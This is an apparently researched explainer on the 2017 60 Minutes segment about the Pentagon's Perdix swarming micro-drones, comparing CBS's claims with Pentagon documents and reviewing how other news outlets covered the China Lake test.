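# "The Coming Swarm": the 60 Minutes report on the Pentagon's Perdix drones and the coverage that followed

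## What were the Perdix drones, and why did the Pentagon let 60 Minutes film them?

"The Coming Swarm" is a 13-minute television report about small military drones that fly as a group. CBS first broadcast it on 8 January 2017 on *60 Minutes*, its Sunday-evening news magazine. David Martin, the network's national security correspondent, presented the report, and Mary Walsh produced it. In its main scene, three Navy F/A-18 jets release about a hundred Perdix drones over the weapons range at China Lake, in the California desert. An operator on the ground gives the whole group a task, and software on board the drones determines where each one flies.

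The drones belonged to the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which Ash Carter created in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. Its job was to take equipment that the armed forces already had, or could buy commercially, and find uses for it that an opponent would not expect. Carter did not want the office to be another source of ten- and fifteen-year programmes, he explained in a February 2016 speech, published by the Department of Defense as *Remarks Previewing the FY 2017 Defense Budget*. He chose William Roper, a physicist with an Oxford doctorate in mathematics who had worked on missile defence, to run it. The office employed only a few dozen people, according to Motherboard's *Swarms of Tiny Perdix Drones Could Accompany US Fighter Jets*, but its annual budget grew from $50 million to $900 million under Roper, according to a University of Mississippi speaker's biography, *Will Roper*.

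### A drone that fits a flare dispenser

Students in MIT's aeronautics department built the first Perdix drone in 2010, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, or in 2011, according to The Drive's *The Pentagon is Developing a System to Launch Dozens of Mini-Drones*. Mortimer's *MIT Perdix flies under F-16* (2016) notes that the drone was originally meant to be launched from high-altitude balloons, and the students gave it folding wings that could take a launch load of 300 times the force of gravity. Lemelson-MIT's *Tony Tao* says that Tao, a graduate student, led a team that designed a high-altitude swarming drone called Locust, which then went to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the university's defence research centre. Locust was almost certainly an earlier name for Perdix. The laboratory began modifying the students' design for military use in 2013.

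The version CBS filmed weighed 290 grams. It had a 6.5-inch body, an 11.8-inch wingspan and a 2.6-inch propeller, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. It flew at roughly 40 to 60 knots (46 to 69 miles an hour) and stayed up for a little over 20 minutes, long enough to cover about 17 nautical miles in a straight line. Roper told Martin on air that when he first held one, he thought it looked like a toy.

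Much of the Perdix's design follows from the decision to carry it in a fighter jet's flare dispensers, which eject burning flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles. These are among the few places from which a crew can eject anything from a fast jet. The drone has to be very small to fit, and it has to survive the cold because nothing regulates the temperature inside. Roper told reporters in September 2016 that a hobbyist's drone would not do, since hobbyists "probably don't need something that works at minus-40", according to Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers*. A carbon-fibre canister shields each drone from the wind as it leaves the jet, then falls away.

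Everything inside a Perdix was commercial. Anyone could order the parts by number and build one, Roper said. The laboratory added a shell, which was 3D-printed until the sixth generation, when it was injection-moulded instead. SCO reasoned that the smartphone industry would keep improving chips and batteries at its own expense, and that the drone could improve by using them. A new generation came out every six or seven months, Roper said in a 2017 interview for Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*.

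### How one operator directs the swarm

Each drone's computer starts up while the drone is falling from the aircraft. The software has to work out which way up the drone is, then correct for small differences in weight between drones, which exist because commercial parts vary. Once the drone is flying steadily, it makes radio contact with the others.

The operator gives instructions to the swarm as a whole, never to an individual aircraft. SCO calls each instruction a "play", a term from team sports, where the coach calls a play and the players run it. A play might be to watch a field. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics programme, told Smithsonian magazine that a playbook lets a person express what the robots should do without typing lines of code.

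In the segment, Martin follows a group of eight drones on a computer screen, and Roper explains that their mission is "as a team go fly down the road", words that CBS also used in its advance publicity, CBS News' *Preview*. The drones divide the road among themselves. Each one transmits its position and what it is doing, and receives the same from the other seven. If two are heading for the same stretch of road, their messages reveal the overlap, one switches to a stretch that is still free, and the next round of messages passes the change to the rest. (Roper did not explain on air how the software picks the drone that gives way, so that step is a reconstruction.) These exchanges run many times a second while the group is first organizing itself, and Roper conceded, in the version of the segment that CBS later repeated in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*, that it looks "helter-skelter". His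 team wanted the drones to settle on a good enough division of the road and proceed, rather than search for the best possible one.

If one of the eight drones then fails, the other seven can cover its stretch. No drone is in charge, so losing any one of them would not stop the others. In the Department of Defense press release of 9 January 2017, Roper described the drones as "sharing one distributed brain", meaning that their many small computers divide the work by exchanging messages.

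That traffic also limits how large a swarm can be. SCO describes every drone as communicating with every other, which means 28 pairs for eight drones and 5,253 for 103. The load need not grow as steeply as the number of pairs, because a single radio transmission can reach many receivers, but Cummings named bandwidth as the practical constraint on size.

The drones are therefore autonomous only in a fairly narrow sense. Their software determines how to carry out a play but cannot switch to a different one. The Strategic Capabilities Office said this limit is why operators can predict what the swarm will do.

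### Tests and publicity before the broadcast

The Air Force Test Pilot School made the first air drop of Perdix drones in September 2014, from the flare canisters of F-16s at Edwards Air Force Base in California. SCO gives the 2014 date, while Air Force Magazine gives 2015. The Navy also dates its first work with Perdix to 2014, so the earlier year is probably right.

In September 2015, according to SCO, Perdix drones flew in Northern Edge, a US Pacific Command exercise in Alaska. Crews flew 90 missions, watching targets on land and at sea, and one flight launched a swarm of 20 drones. Roper said his engineers could use what they learned from a flight to change the design or software and fly again the next day.

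Three F/A-18s then released 103 drones at China Lake in October 2016. The Navy called it a graduation exercise and dated it to 25 October in NAVAIR's *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake*, but Air Force Magazine gives the 26th. Alex Ordway, a Navy test engineer, said the swarm was more than three times as large as any previously known. The exercise was more about the software than the number of drones. Roper's team took individual drones out of the group in flight to see whether the others would detect the gap and relay that information, then put them back to see whether the group would assign them tasks again. A drone that failed to respond within 60 seconds received a shutdown signal. Roper said more than 90 per cent survived the release, whereas many of the early models had failed in the cold or never made radio contact. The team came up with the final manoeuvre at the range and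 programmed it within hours.

Perdix was already public by then. Carter had disclosed SCO's existence in a February 2016 speech, which mentioned micro-drones "kicked out the back of a fighter jet" over Alaska but did not name them. The Washington Post named them in March and published Pentagon video of a release, and other outlets quickly picked up the story. Motherboard captioned the footage as a June 2015 test, three months before SCO's date for Alaska, so either it shows a separate flight or one of the dates is wrong. Robert Work, by then the deputy secretary of defense, had already told the trade publication Breaking Defense to imagine an aircraft dropping 30 of these drones against an air defence system, and said, "We've tested it and it works." At the drone news site sUAS News, Gary Mortimer complained that people in the industry were always getting excited about things that had existed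 for years.

In September Roper showed reporters a Perdix and its canister, and told them that SCO had made more than 500 flights, about 300 of them from aircraft. The drone was therefore already public by January, when CBS reported on a much larger test that no one had yet covered in any detail, and showed good pictures of it.

### The filming

60 Minutes nearly failed to get pictures of the drones. According to CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*, Martin and Walsh had persuaded the Defense Department to let them film, and Walsh first sent a cameraman, Ron Dean, to Fort Devens, an Army base in Massachusetts, to see whether he could film one or two Perdix in flight. The drones went almost out of sight as soon as they took off, and Dean came back with footage of clouds and a passing bird.

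The team was close to dropping the story when someone suggested that a cameraman who could follow a golf ball across the sky might be able to follow a small drone. CBS hired Rudy Niedermeyer, who regularly worked on golf tournaments, and took him to China Lake a month later. He found the drones harder to follow than golf balls, because an experienced operator can anticipate the curve of a ball, but a Perdix turns whenever its software directs it to. Walsh said that even the technicians could not control where the drones went. This only partly conflicts with SCO's assurance of predictability, since the operator knows which job the swarm will do but not the path any one drone will take.

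Niedermeyer used a Sony camera that records 480 frames a second. At 30 frames a second, the American television standard, a drone flying at 45 miles an hour moves about 67 centimetres between frames, four times its own length. At 480 frames a second it moves about four centimetres, and one second of flight lasts sixteen seconds on screen. Another cameraman, Justin Hall, who usually shot replays at major sports events, set up an even faster camera. Niedermeyer practised on groups of one to eight drones, starting with a wide shot and gradually tightening it. The crew needed almost two days to learn how to film the drones.

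60 Minutes had unusual access to a test that might have gone badly. According to NAVAIR, Martin and a production crew of ten spent six days at the base. One of the Navy's photographs shows Ordway going over a day's footage with Martin and Walsh.

### Why the Pentagon agreed

Martin asked Roper about this on camera. Roper said that when the request first came up he thought it "sounds like a horrible idea", because he did not want the test to fail in front of CBS. He then decided that fear of failure alone was not a good enough reason to refuse. He added that "we also wanted the world to see that we're doing some new things."

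The first half of the answer explains why he stopped objecting. The second half gives the actual motive, and it matches what he and Carter were telling other audiences that week. On 28 October 2016, two or three days after the test, Carter spoke at a Washington conference on the "third offset", the Pentagon's plan to use new technology to stay ahead of Russia and China. In *Remarks on "The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense"*, Carter (2016) said that SCO's swarming drones had taken "a large step forward just this week" and that his listeners would hear more in the coming months. Later in the speech he said that new weapons would have to "be demonstrated so that they're effective in deterring future conflict". He did not name Perdix or mention CBS, which had just filmed the test. Air Force Magazine linked SCO's projects to deterrence in its headline *Demonstrate to Deter*.

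At the same conference, Roper described a balance between capabilities "that we show to the world for deterrence" and those kept hidden for use in a war, according to Pellerin's report for the Pentagon's news service, *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office is Near-Term Part of Third Offset*. His biography lists analyzing options for revealing capabilities before a conflict as one of his office's tasks. He also warned that a great power will copy whatever it sees. By that test, revealing Perdix gave away little, because its parts were on general sale and its video had been on the Post's website since March. Revealing what the drones might one day carry would have given away more, and when Air Force Magazine asked about specific missions, Roper declined to discuss them, saying that surprise is what makes new technology useful.

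SCO also had a more ordinary reason to want attention. It developed systems but did not keep them, so one of the armed services had to agree to take over Perdix and pay for it. In January 2017 the office was also looking for companies that could build the drones in batches of up to 1,000. Going public in 2016 had already raised SCO's profile and brought in ideas from industry, according to Aviation Week's *Out Of The Shadows*. In CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Roper recalled a secret fighter programme whose budget shrank every year, and said it is "not wise" in that position for nobody to know what you are doing. He was talking about a different project, with hindsight. No official has said that SCO let CBS film to win over buyers, though someone there probably considered it.

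The deterrence motive is better supported, since Roper gave a version of it himself on camera. It also gives some support to the complaint in The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon*. However, the request to film seems to have come from CBS. The network says that its reporters did the persuading, and Roper's account of his own reluctance fits that. The Pentagon then made use of the film, announcing the test the day after the broadcast and referring readers to Sunday's programme to see it.

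## What did the broadcast tell viewers, and do the Pentagon's documents agree?

Perdix takes up about five of the segment's 13 minutes. Martin spends the rest on robots that recognize faces, a crewless ship, and an interview with a general about whether to let machines kill. He opens with a claim about artificial intelligence that the Pentagon did not make about Perdix in either of its January documents.

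### The segment from start to finish

Martin introduces 60 Minutes' *New generation of drones set to revolutionize warfare* (2017) with the remotely piloted drones of the previous 15 years and says that a new generation will fly without a person at a joystick. He says artificial intelligence runs some of these machines and allows them to learn, "getting better each time". He tells viewers to think of it as "the coming swarm" and calls it "already a military reality". He describes the Perdix over the California desert as "like nothing the US military has ever fielded before", but fielding a weapon usually means issuing it to units for use, and no unit had been issued Perdix.

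In the early flights, operators told the drones to patrol three square miles, and the software worked out how. Martin says Perdix could act as decoys, jam enemy radar, or carry phone cameras and hunt fleeing terrorists, a list Inverse also quoted. The Strategic Capabilities Office's fact sheet mentions only low-altitude surveillance "and other missions". The decoy role has some support in the budget request sent to Congress in May 2017, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). Under a project to upgrade an air-launched decoy, it lists a large air-dropped swarm demonstration for fiscal 2017 (which began on 1 October 2016). The entry does not name Perdix, but it almost certainly refers to the China Lake test.

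Martin next says the Pentagon spends $3 billion a year on autonomous systems, without giving a source. The total depends heavily on what is counted. Gettinger (2018), in *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request*, reviewed more than 300 budget lines and found $9.39 billion for unmanned systems and related technology, but only $866 million of that was for autonomy, teaming and swarms. His figures are for a budget request two years later, so they do not show that Martin was wrong.

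At the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, a ground robot and a small flying one search a mock village for a suspect and report to a Marine captain's tablet. Martin plays the suspect. The team had run about 50,000 photographs of him through its software, which recognizes him as soon as he appears on the robot's camera. A team member says the chance of error is about 1 in 10,000.

Nobody in the segment explains what kind of error that is. Face-recognition software compares a camera image with stored pictures, scores the likeness, and reports a match if the score is high enough. The figure probably means that one stranger in 10,000 would score high enough to pass for Martin. If so, a robot that scanned 50,000 strangers would produce about five false matches on average. Even if it also found the right man, each person it flagged would have only about a one-in-six chance of being him. Martin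 was an easy target in another way too, because he had been on television for decades, and few fugitives have 50,000 pictures of them available.

The robots then send his coordinates to a missile boat in the Potomac River, which The War Zone identified as the M80 Stiletto. Their software also aims the boat's weapon while a Navy officer on board supervises. A missile would have hit Martin's position only with the officer's permission, so this was not an autonomous weapon, which would attack without further human action. Martin says the robots are about three years from being ready for battle. The Marine captain adds that the Corps is looking into arming them so they can shoot back.

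Martin reads out a Pentagon directive that requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Martin's paraphrase, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, takes this to mean that only humans will make life-or-death decisions. The directive's wording is looser, because someone has to judge what level is appropriate for a given weapon, and it does not obviously require a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense also went further than the directive in its release the next day, which reported Roper's view that humans "will always be in the loop".

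Selva also tells Martin that machines overtook people at image recognition about five years earlier. He says a ski mask would not prevent a man from being identified if his eyes showed, because the distance between his pupils is "very likely unique to you and a handful of other humans". That can't be right, because the spacing of adults' eyes varies by only two or three centimetres. Many people share any given measurement, so software has to combine it with other features. When Martin asks why the machine should not make the decision if it is the better judge, Selva calls it a question of ethics and admits he does not know where this is heading.

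The broadcast then turns to the Sea Hunter, a three-hulled Navy ship meant to follow diesel-powered submarines for weeks at a time. Its programme manager says the Navy could buy 50 to 100 of them for the price of one warship. Martin cautions viewers that the ship had run autonomously for only a few weeks, still carried a crew just in case, and was at least two years from crossing the Pacific alone.

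Then the three jets release the big swarm at China Lake. The drones flash in the sun and draw together in front of the cameras until their batteries run low. Martin says there are still "reams of data" to analyze, but Roper is confident that Perdix has passed its "final exam".

Martin closes by saying he has heard people call autonomy the biggest thing in military technology since nuclear weapons. Roper answers, "I think I might agree with that, David," and explains that by the biggest thing he means something that will "change everything". Roper is hedging, and he is talking about autonomy in general. CBS News left out the hedge in its preview and wrote that he agrees. The summary above the introduction in 60 Minutes applied the comparison to autonomous drones themselves. The Pentagon made no such comparison in its release, but called the China Lake test "one of the most significant tests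 of autonomous systems under development" by the department.

### Where CBS and the Pentagon differ

| Subject | CBS | Pentagon | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the jets | "Almost the speed of sound" | Mach 0.6 | No, CBS overstated it |
| Number of drones | 104 | 103 | Probably a miscount or a mishearing |
| Size of the swarm | The largest ever | "One of the world's largest" | Yes, but CBS claimed more |
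| Control | Technicians can't control where the drones go | Operators can predict the swarm, because the drones cannot change plays | Yes, since each drone's path can vary while the swarm's task stays fixed |
| Readiness | Could be operational in 2017 | In development, with a search for companies able to build 1,000 in 2017 | Yes, but CBS implied more progress |

At minus 10 degrees Celsius, the temperature the Department of Defense gave for the test, sound travels at about 730 miles an hour and Mach 0.6 is about 440. The force of the wind rises roughly with the square of the speed, so a drone leaving a jet at Mach 0.6 meets only about 40 per cent of the force it would meet at Mach 0.95. Martin called surviving the ejection the first test for Perdix, and viewers would have thought it harder than it was. CBS may have picked up the phrase from SCO, since Air Force Magazine, after interviewing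 Roper, also wrote of drones that had to survive "moving at the speed of sound". The magazine also described colder conditions than those in the test, down to minus 20 or minus 30 degrees Fahrenheit (about minus 29 to minus 34 Celsius).

The count of 104 comes from an automatic transcript of 60 Minutes, in which someone calls out "104 alive" during the release. The transcript also renders Perdix as "purdits", so the number may be a transcription error too. The word "alive" is harder to explain, because Roper later said that upwards of 90 per cent of the drones survived, which suggests that some were lost. Up to ten of the 103 could have failed without contradicting him. Neither CBS nor the Pentagon mentioned any failures in January.

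Whether the swarm was the largest ever depends on what counts as a swarm. In its fact sheet, the Strategic Capabilities Office distinguished Perdix from "preprogrammed, synchronized individuals", meaning drones that each follow a path set in advance. A record is easier to defend if displays of such drones don't count. The Pentagon still worded its claim more cautiously than CBS News, which wrote "the largest autonomous drone swarm ever" without qualification. On air, Martin also made a safer claim, that the swarm was more than three times larger than anything Roper had tried before.

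### Did viewers see artificial intelligence?

Martin says that at Quantico the robot's artificial intelligence had spent the night before learning what he looked like. But no machine in the segment improves from one attempt to the next, though the opening had led viewers to expect that kind of learning.

The case for Perdix is much weaker. The Pentagon called the drones autonomous but did not mention artificial intelligence, learning or face recognition in the release or the fact sheet. The Strategic Capabilities Office expected "more advanced autonomy" only in the next version, the seventh generation. About eight months after the test, Air Force Magazine reported that the seventh generation might include software that teaches itself, and that Roper would not say what he wanted Perdix to learn. This strongly implies that the drones CBS filmed did not learn.

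SCO used the term for other projects. The next year's budget request, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), describes machine-learning algorithms for two SCO sensor projects, Hoover and Carnac, but mentions none in its entry for the new Perdix. That entry is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence.

Many researchers use a broader definition of artificial intelligence, which includes software that plans a task and divides it among several machines. Perdix meets that definition because its software can split a road between eight drones. However, Martin had introduced artificial intelligence to viewers as something that allows machines to learn.

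CBS did draw the distinction for anyone listening closely. Martin calls many autonomous systems "much more sophisticated" than a swarm of Perdix before introducing the Quantico robots as machines that run on artificial intelligence. In its preview, CBS News said that the ground robot and the ship could learn, but did not say this of Perdix. (The evidence is thin even for the ship, because Martin's statement that it "has to learn" the rules for avoiding collisions may only mean that engineers had more software to write.) But the opening moves from machines that learn to the Perdix swarm in under a minute, and I suspect most viewers thought the small drones could learn too.

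### What the footage can show about the swarm's software

The Department of Defense credited the swarm with "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". Viewers can see some of the formation flying as the drones draw together, but not how the drones do it. The swarm could have looked much the same from the ground if engineers had loaded a fixed path into each drone beforehand.

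To tell whether the drones are making decisions collectively, someone has to remove a drone or change the task in flight, then check the radio logs to see whether the other drones redistributed the work. Martin asks viewers to imagine the split-second calculations a human would need to keep the drones from crashing into each other. The footage does not show whether the software was making such calculations or the drones were far enough apart not to need them. The computer display of eight drones sharing a road is better evidence of collective decision-making, though it covers a small and fairly easy case.

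Roper's team disturbed the swarm at China Lake by taking drones out and putting them back. Eight months later, while the team was still sifting the data, he told Air Force Magazine that "everything appeared to work according to plan". He said "check the box for that" on whether the software let the drones work as a team without step-by-step instructions. He did not say how many drones the team removed, how quickly the others responded or how much of the task they completed, and the release and the fact sheet contain no such measurements either. Roper may well be right, and he was open about the failures of earlier versions, but the public case for self-healing depends on his statements.

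### What happened to Perdix after the broadcast

CBS made its forecast more strongly in some places than in others. On air, Martin said that Perdix could become operational "as early as this year". In a shorter blurb, CBS News wrote that the Pentagon was already "starting to field" autonomous drones.

Roper had been more tentative in September 2016, when he said that the real question at the end of the next fiscal year would be "is it ready for transition to the Air Force", according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV*. ExecutiveGov, summarizing another magazine's report, described this as a plan to hand Perdix over by the end of fiscal 2017, on 30 September. In January 2017 the Pentagon said that SCO was working with the armed services to move Perdix into "existing programs of record", meaning programmes with approved requirements and funding. SCO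 was also looking for companies that could build 1,000 drones that year, a step that comes well before ordering them.

Roper told Air Force Magazine that by mid-2017 the Marine Corps, Air Force, Navy and special operations forces were all interested, but they had not decided what they wanted. He said he did not ask partners to sign up until they knew what they were signing up for.

The budget requests show that SCO was designing a replacement for the drone CBS had filmed. In May 2017 the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked for an extra $1.6 million for fiscal 2017 and $7 million for 2018, citing "emergency warfighting readiness requirements". These sums exactly match the budget lines for the seventh-generation Perdix. Despite the urgent wording, the work planned for 2017 was analysis of how fast, how long and how steadily the new drone should fly, along with studies of its battery and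 image processing.

In February 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense requested a further $10.9 million for fiscal 2019, less than one per cent of what it sought for SCO's technology projects under the same heading. The plan for that year was to fly the new version for the first time, start fitting it to aircraft and begin planning a final demonstration. Fiscal 2019 began in October 2018, so the new Perdix would first fly no earlier than about two years after the China Lake test. The money was meant to allow a "smooth transition of capability", which suggests that SCO now intended to hand over the seventh generation instead of the sixth. The request gives no handover date for Perdix, though it does give one for Sea Mob, SCO's group of cooperating unmanned boats, which was to pass to the Navy and Marine Corps in fiscal 2019.

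Perdix is also missing from the table of planned drone purchases that Gettinger compiled from the fiscal 2019 request. The Pentagon wanted to buy 3,250 unmanned aircraft that year, many of them small enough for a soldier to carry, so a lack of interest in small drones doesn't explain the absence. His count leaves out test aircraft bought with research money, so SCO could have had a batch of Perdix built that way without it appearing in the table.

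There is no known public record that Perdix entered service, in 2017 or later, or that anyone ordered the 1,000 drones. SCO keeps many of its plans classified, so a secret purchase is possible.

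## How did other outlets report the test, and was the broadcast journalism or promotion?

About 8.22 million people watched *60 Minutes* on the Sunday in January 2017 when it featured Perdix, according to Nielsen figures published by the Associated Press (2017), making it the 17th most-watched prime-time programme of the week. Fox was still showing a football play-off to 28.4 million people, and among adults under 50 the football had a rating of 9.4, compared with 1.0 for *60 Minutes*, according to TVaholics' *Final Broadcast Ratings* (2017). These figures count live and same-day viewing of the whole hour, so they are only a rough guide to how many people saw the drones.

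From Monday, other outlets also reported the test, and much of their material came from the Pentagon rather than from CBS.

### What the Pentagon supplied

The Department of Defense issued its release on 9 January, with a fact sheet and a video. The fact sheet's file name includes the date 6 January, the Friday before the broadcast, so the Strategic Capabilities Office almost certainly had it ready before the programme aired. Nearly eleven weeks had passed since the test, and the Pentagon had announced nothing apart from Carter's hint in October. It probably waited so that CBS could show the swarm first, though there is no known public record of such an agreement.

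The press office named *60 Minutes* twice in a short text, first citing the programme as documentation of the test. A later paragraph listed the segment's other subjects, the Sea Hunter and the Marine Corps robots, which had no part in the China Lake test. That paragraph doesn't mention Perdix and mainly advertises the segment.

The Department of Defense also presented the test as an early example of small, cheap machines performing "missions once achieved only by large, expensive ones". Gallagher (2017) reported in *DOD successfully tests terrifying swarm of 104 micro-drones*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica, that the drones flew several set tasks and finished by circling a point on the ground. This showed that they could fly together, but the department's description was generous, because the Navy is very unlikely to have sent a large aircraft to do the same tasks.

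Some outlets did little more than repeat the release. James (2017) reproduced it almost word for word in a trade magazine article, *US DOD announces successful micro-drone demonstration*. Rosenzweig, on the national-security law site Lawfare, quoted the opening and added a colleague's remark that "this could be important". The video probably did more to spread the story, because newsrooms could use it without asking CBS for anything. Vice's technology site, Motherboard, wrote that the Pentagon "finally revealed the trial to the public" on 9 January, a day after CBS broadcast it.

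### How Roper's phrases travelled

The phrases "collective organism" and "one distributed brain" come from Roper's statement in the Pentagon's release, and his office used a version of the second in the fact sheet. He used neither phrase on air, so any report that contains them drew on the Pentagon's text, directly or through another outlet.

The BBC's *US military tests swarm of mini-drones launched from jets* (2017) quoted Roper at length, but only after telling readers in its own voice that the drones "share a distributed brain". A picture caption also claimed that they "have a shared mind of their own". Fox News' *Video shows fighter jets launch swarm of tiny drones* (2017) then credited the distributed brain to the BBC, so one news organization was reporting an official's figure of speech on the authority of another. The phrase also appeared, in quotation marks, in the headline of The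 Week's *The Pentagon is testing a swarm of mini-drones*.

The Washington Post wrote of a "hive-mind-controlled drone swarm" in its headline and "remote-controlled aircraft" in its second paragraph, according to an extract in the military-news blog post *The Pentagon's Newest Weapon Is The Drone Swarm* (WNU Editor, 2017). Both are poor descriptions, because a hive mind suggests that the swarm has purposes of its own and remote control suggests that each drone has a pilot.

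The fact sheet's comparison with a sports coach who calls plays would have given readers a better idea, because it includes the person giving the orders. Slavin quoted it in Stars and Stripes, the newspaper for American service members, but few other reporters did.

Roper had also likened the drones to "swarms in nature", and reporters compared them to insects. In the 60 Minutes transcript, someone watching at China Lake compared the descending drones to a plague of locusts. The news agency AFP opened its *Pentagon successfully tests micro-drone swarm* (2017) with "a 21st-century version of locusts". The Week chose "robotic insects", and Business Insider chose killer bees. The Pentagon's video encouraged these comparisons, since the drones are audible in it from the ground. Gallagher suggested that the noise might be called terrifying, and Digital Trends' *The sound of 103 micro drones launched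 from an F/A-18* said in its headline that readers would have nightmares.

### What reporters kept, added and dropped

Snow, writing in Military Times, kept most of the Pentagon's wording but strengthened its claims. The Pentagon had called the swarm "one of the world's largest", but Snow wrote that it was the "largest-ever test" of the technology and attributed this to defence officials. He also described the 2015 exercise in Alaska as the first successful swarm test, when SCO had called it "one of the first swarms containing 20 drones". AFP credited the Pentagon with testing the world's largest swarm. The claim that the swarm was the largest is not in the Pentagon's release. An official may have made it in conversation, or both outlets may have picked it up from CBS.

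More importantly, AFP also told readers that "improvements in artificial intelligence" had made the test possible, and called it a step towards new autonomous weapons. Neither statement came from the release, so AFP's readers could come away with the same impression of Perdix as CBS viewers.

Slavin stayed closest to the fact sheet and retold CBS's story of the struggling golf cameraman. He wrote that the swarms fly faster than 68 miles an hour, but that is the drone's top listed speed. His opening says SCO "unveiled" the swarm "to millions of television viewers Sunday night on CBS". That is a fair description of how the publicity worked, because it presents the unveiling as the Pentagon's and CBS as the place where it happened.

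The BBC sought an outside view from Elizabeth Quintana of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. She said that small, cheap, disposable drones "seem to be one solution" to air defences built to spot large, fast aircraft. She expected the military to use Perdix for surveillance in the near term, and noted that China had great expertise in making drones. The BBC's summary was much firmer than Quintana, describing the drones as "able to dodge air defence systems". The Next Web's *US military test flooded the sky with a swarm of surveillance drones* (2017), written from the BBC's report, called Perdix "a new air defense system", although Quintana had been discussing how to get past such systems.

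Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* gives the best explanation of why anyone would want a swarm. Kelsey Atherton compared the cost of an anti-aircraft missile, about $45,000, with the roughly $18 million cost of a Reaper, the large armed drone that American crews fly remotely. Firing that missile at a Reaper is a bargain for the defender, but firing it at one small drone is a poor trade when 102 others are still flying the same mission. CBS had called Perdix "cheap and expendable" without explaining how that helps a commander.

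| Report | Mentions *60 Minutes*? | Claim about the swarm's size | Uses named | Humans in the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (Military Times) | Yes | Largest ever | Surveillance | No |
| Slavin (Stars and Stripes) | Yes | None | Gathering intelligence | No |
| BBC | No | None | Surveillance, evading air defences | No |
| Popular Science | Yes | None | Drawing costly missile fire; explosive versions possible later | Yes |
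| AFP | No | World's largest | Overwhelming defences | Only "under human direction" |
| Vice (Motherboard) | No | None | Scouting, decoys, attack | No |

Popular Science was the only one of the six to carry the release's statement about humans in the loop, and it changed the meaning slightly. Roper had been describing the Pentagon's idea of a "future battle network", whereas Atherton wrote that he had emphasized "that there was a human in the loop", as though Roper were describing the test. Atherton was not wholly reassured, and ended by wondering how much human control there was. TechNewsWorld's *Pentagon Battle-Tests Micro Drone Swarm* kept the Pentagon's next point, that such machines help people make better decisions faster, but dropped the loop. (The headline is wrong as well, since nobody had tested Perdix in battle.)

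Reporters left out the release's only assurance about human control, though it was a vague one. An operator who tells a swarm to search a field is in the loop in some sense, but that does not settle who would have to approve a strike if the drones carried weapons.

### Was Perdix an attack drone?

Business Insider put the killer bees in the headline of *The Pentagon just tested drones that can attack an enemy*. The World Economic Forum republished Szoldra's article as *The Pentagon is testing hundreds of miniature attack drones*, with a photograph of a drone above a New Year's Day swim at Coney Island. In both versions, Szoldra describes expendable surveillance aircraft that could also overwhelm an enemy's defences. He cites no official who said that Perdix would attack anything.

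CBS and the Pentagon had named three uses for Perdix: surveillance, decoys and jamming. Hess based his Inverse article, *Perdix Drones Are the Riskiest Things Coming Out of the Pentagon*, on the broadcast and concluded that Perdix was "not primarily an offensive tool". That is closer to the evidence than the headlines, which described the drones themselves as attacking, but it makes the drone sound a little too harmless. Perdix could have been part of an attack without carrying a weapon, because decoys and jammers help bombers and missiles reach their targets. Szoldra also quotes Roper explaining in October that saturating a defender makes the defender spend time and money.

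Other writers speculated about armed versions and said that they were speculating. Vice imagined each drone with a tiny warhead, so that a swarm would work like a smart cluster bomb, and Gallagher suggested "self-guiding flying hand grenades". The standard American hand grenade weighs about 400 grams and a whole Perdix weighs 290, so an armed version would need a much smaller charge or a bigger drone. Atherton thought the hard part was making the drones autonomous, not arming them. That is plausible for small drones in general, but less so for one that has to fit in a flare dispenser.

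### Two critics who wanted different questions

Tyler Rogoway of The War Zone published his "infomercial" article the day after the broadcast. He thought the segment looked as if someone had called the Pentagon's press office, asked about swarms and filmed whatever it offered. He wanted Martin to ask the obvious next question: if shoebox-sized drones can do this, what could a swarm of fighter-sized drones do, and why is nobody flying one? He wrote that large combat drones had shown "revolutionary promise" in the 2000s and that the Air Force had since stopped talking about them. He was nearly certain that a few existed in secret, though he gave no evidence for this in the article. His question didn't depend on their existence, because he thought the country would be in worse trouble without them.

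Rogoway also objected that Martin raised the ethics of autonomy but did not press officials on it. He expected Russia and China to let machines decide what to kill whenever this gave them an advantage, and he cited Russia's recent bombing of urban areas with unguided weapons as a sign that ethical objections would carry little weight. Keeping a person in the loop slows a weapon down, so he thought a country that insisted on it would lose most of the benefit of autonomy. He wanted officials to say whether the United States was wise to accept that handicap.

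The argument also depends on machines choosing targets well enough to make the extra speed worthwhile, since an army gains little by hitting the wrong targets faster. Rogoway does not defend this assumption. But he was asking for a debate that viewers did not get, and he wanted it to include people who "don't make a paycheck" from the Defense Department or its programmes.

He was right on that last point. The six people interviewed in the segment all worked for the military or on its projects: Roper, General Selva, a Marine captain, a Navy officer, the Sea Hunter's programme manager and a member of the team behind the face-recognition software. Other outlets found outside experts within days. Vice quoted Dan Ward, a former Air Force officer, who feared that senior leaders would "help" Perdix by burdening it with too much money, staff and complexity. Mike Blades, an industry analyst, told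 TechNewsWorld that an enemy might jam the drones or take them over. CBS viewers heard that Perdix could jam radar, but nobody in the segment mentioned that an opponent might jam the radio links the swarm depends on.

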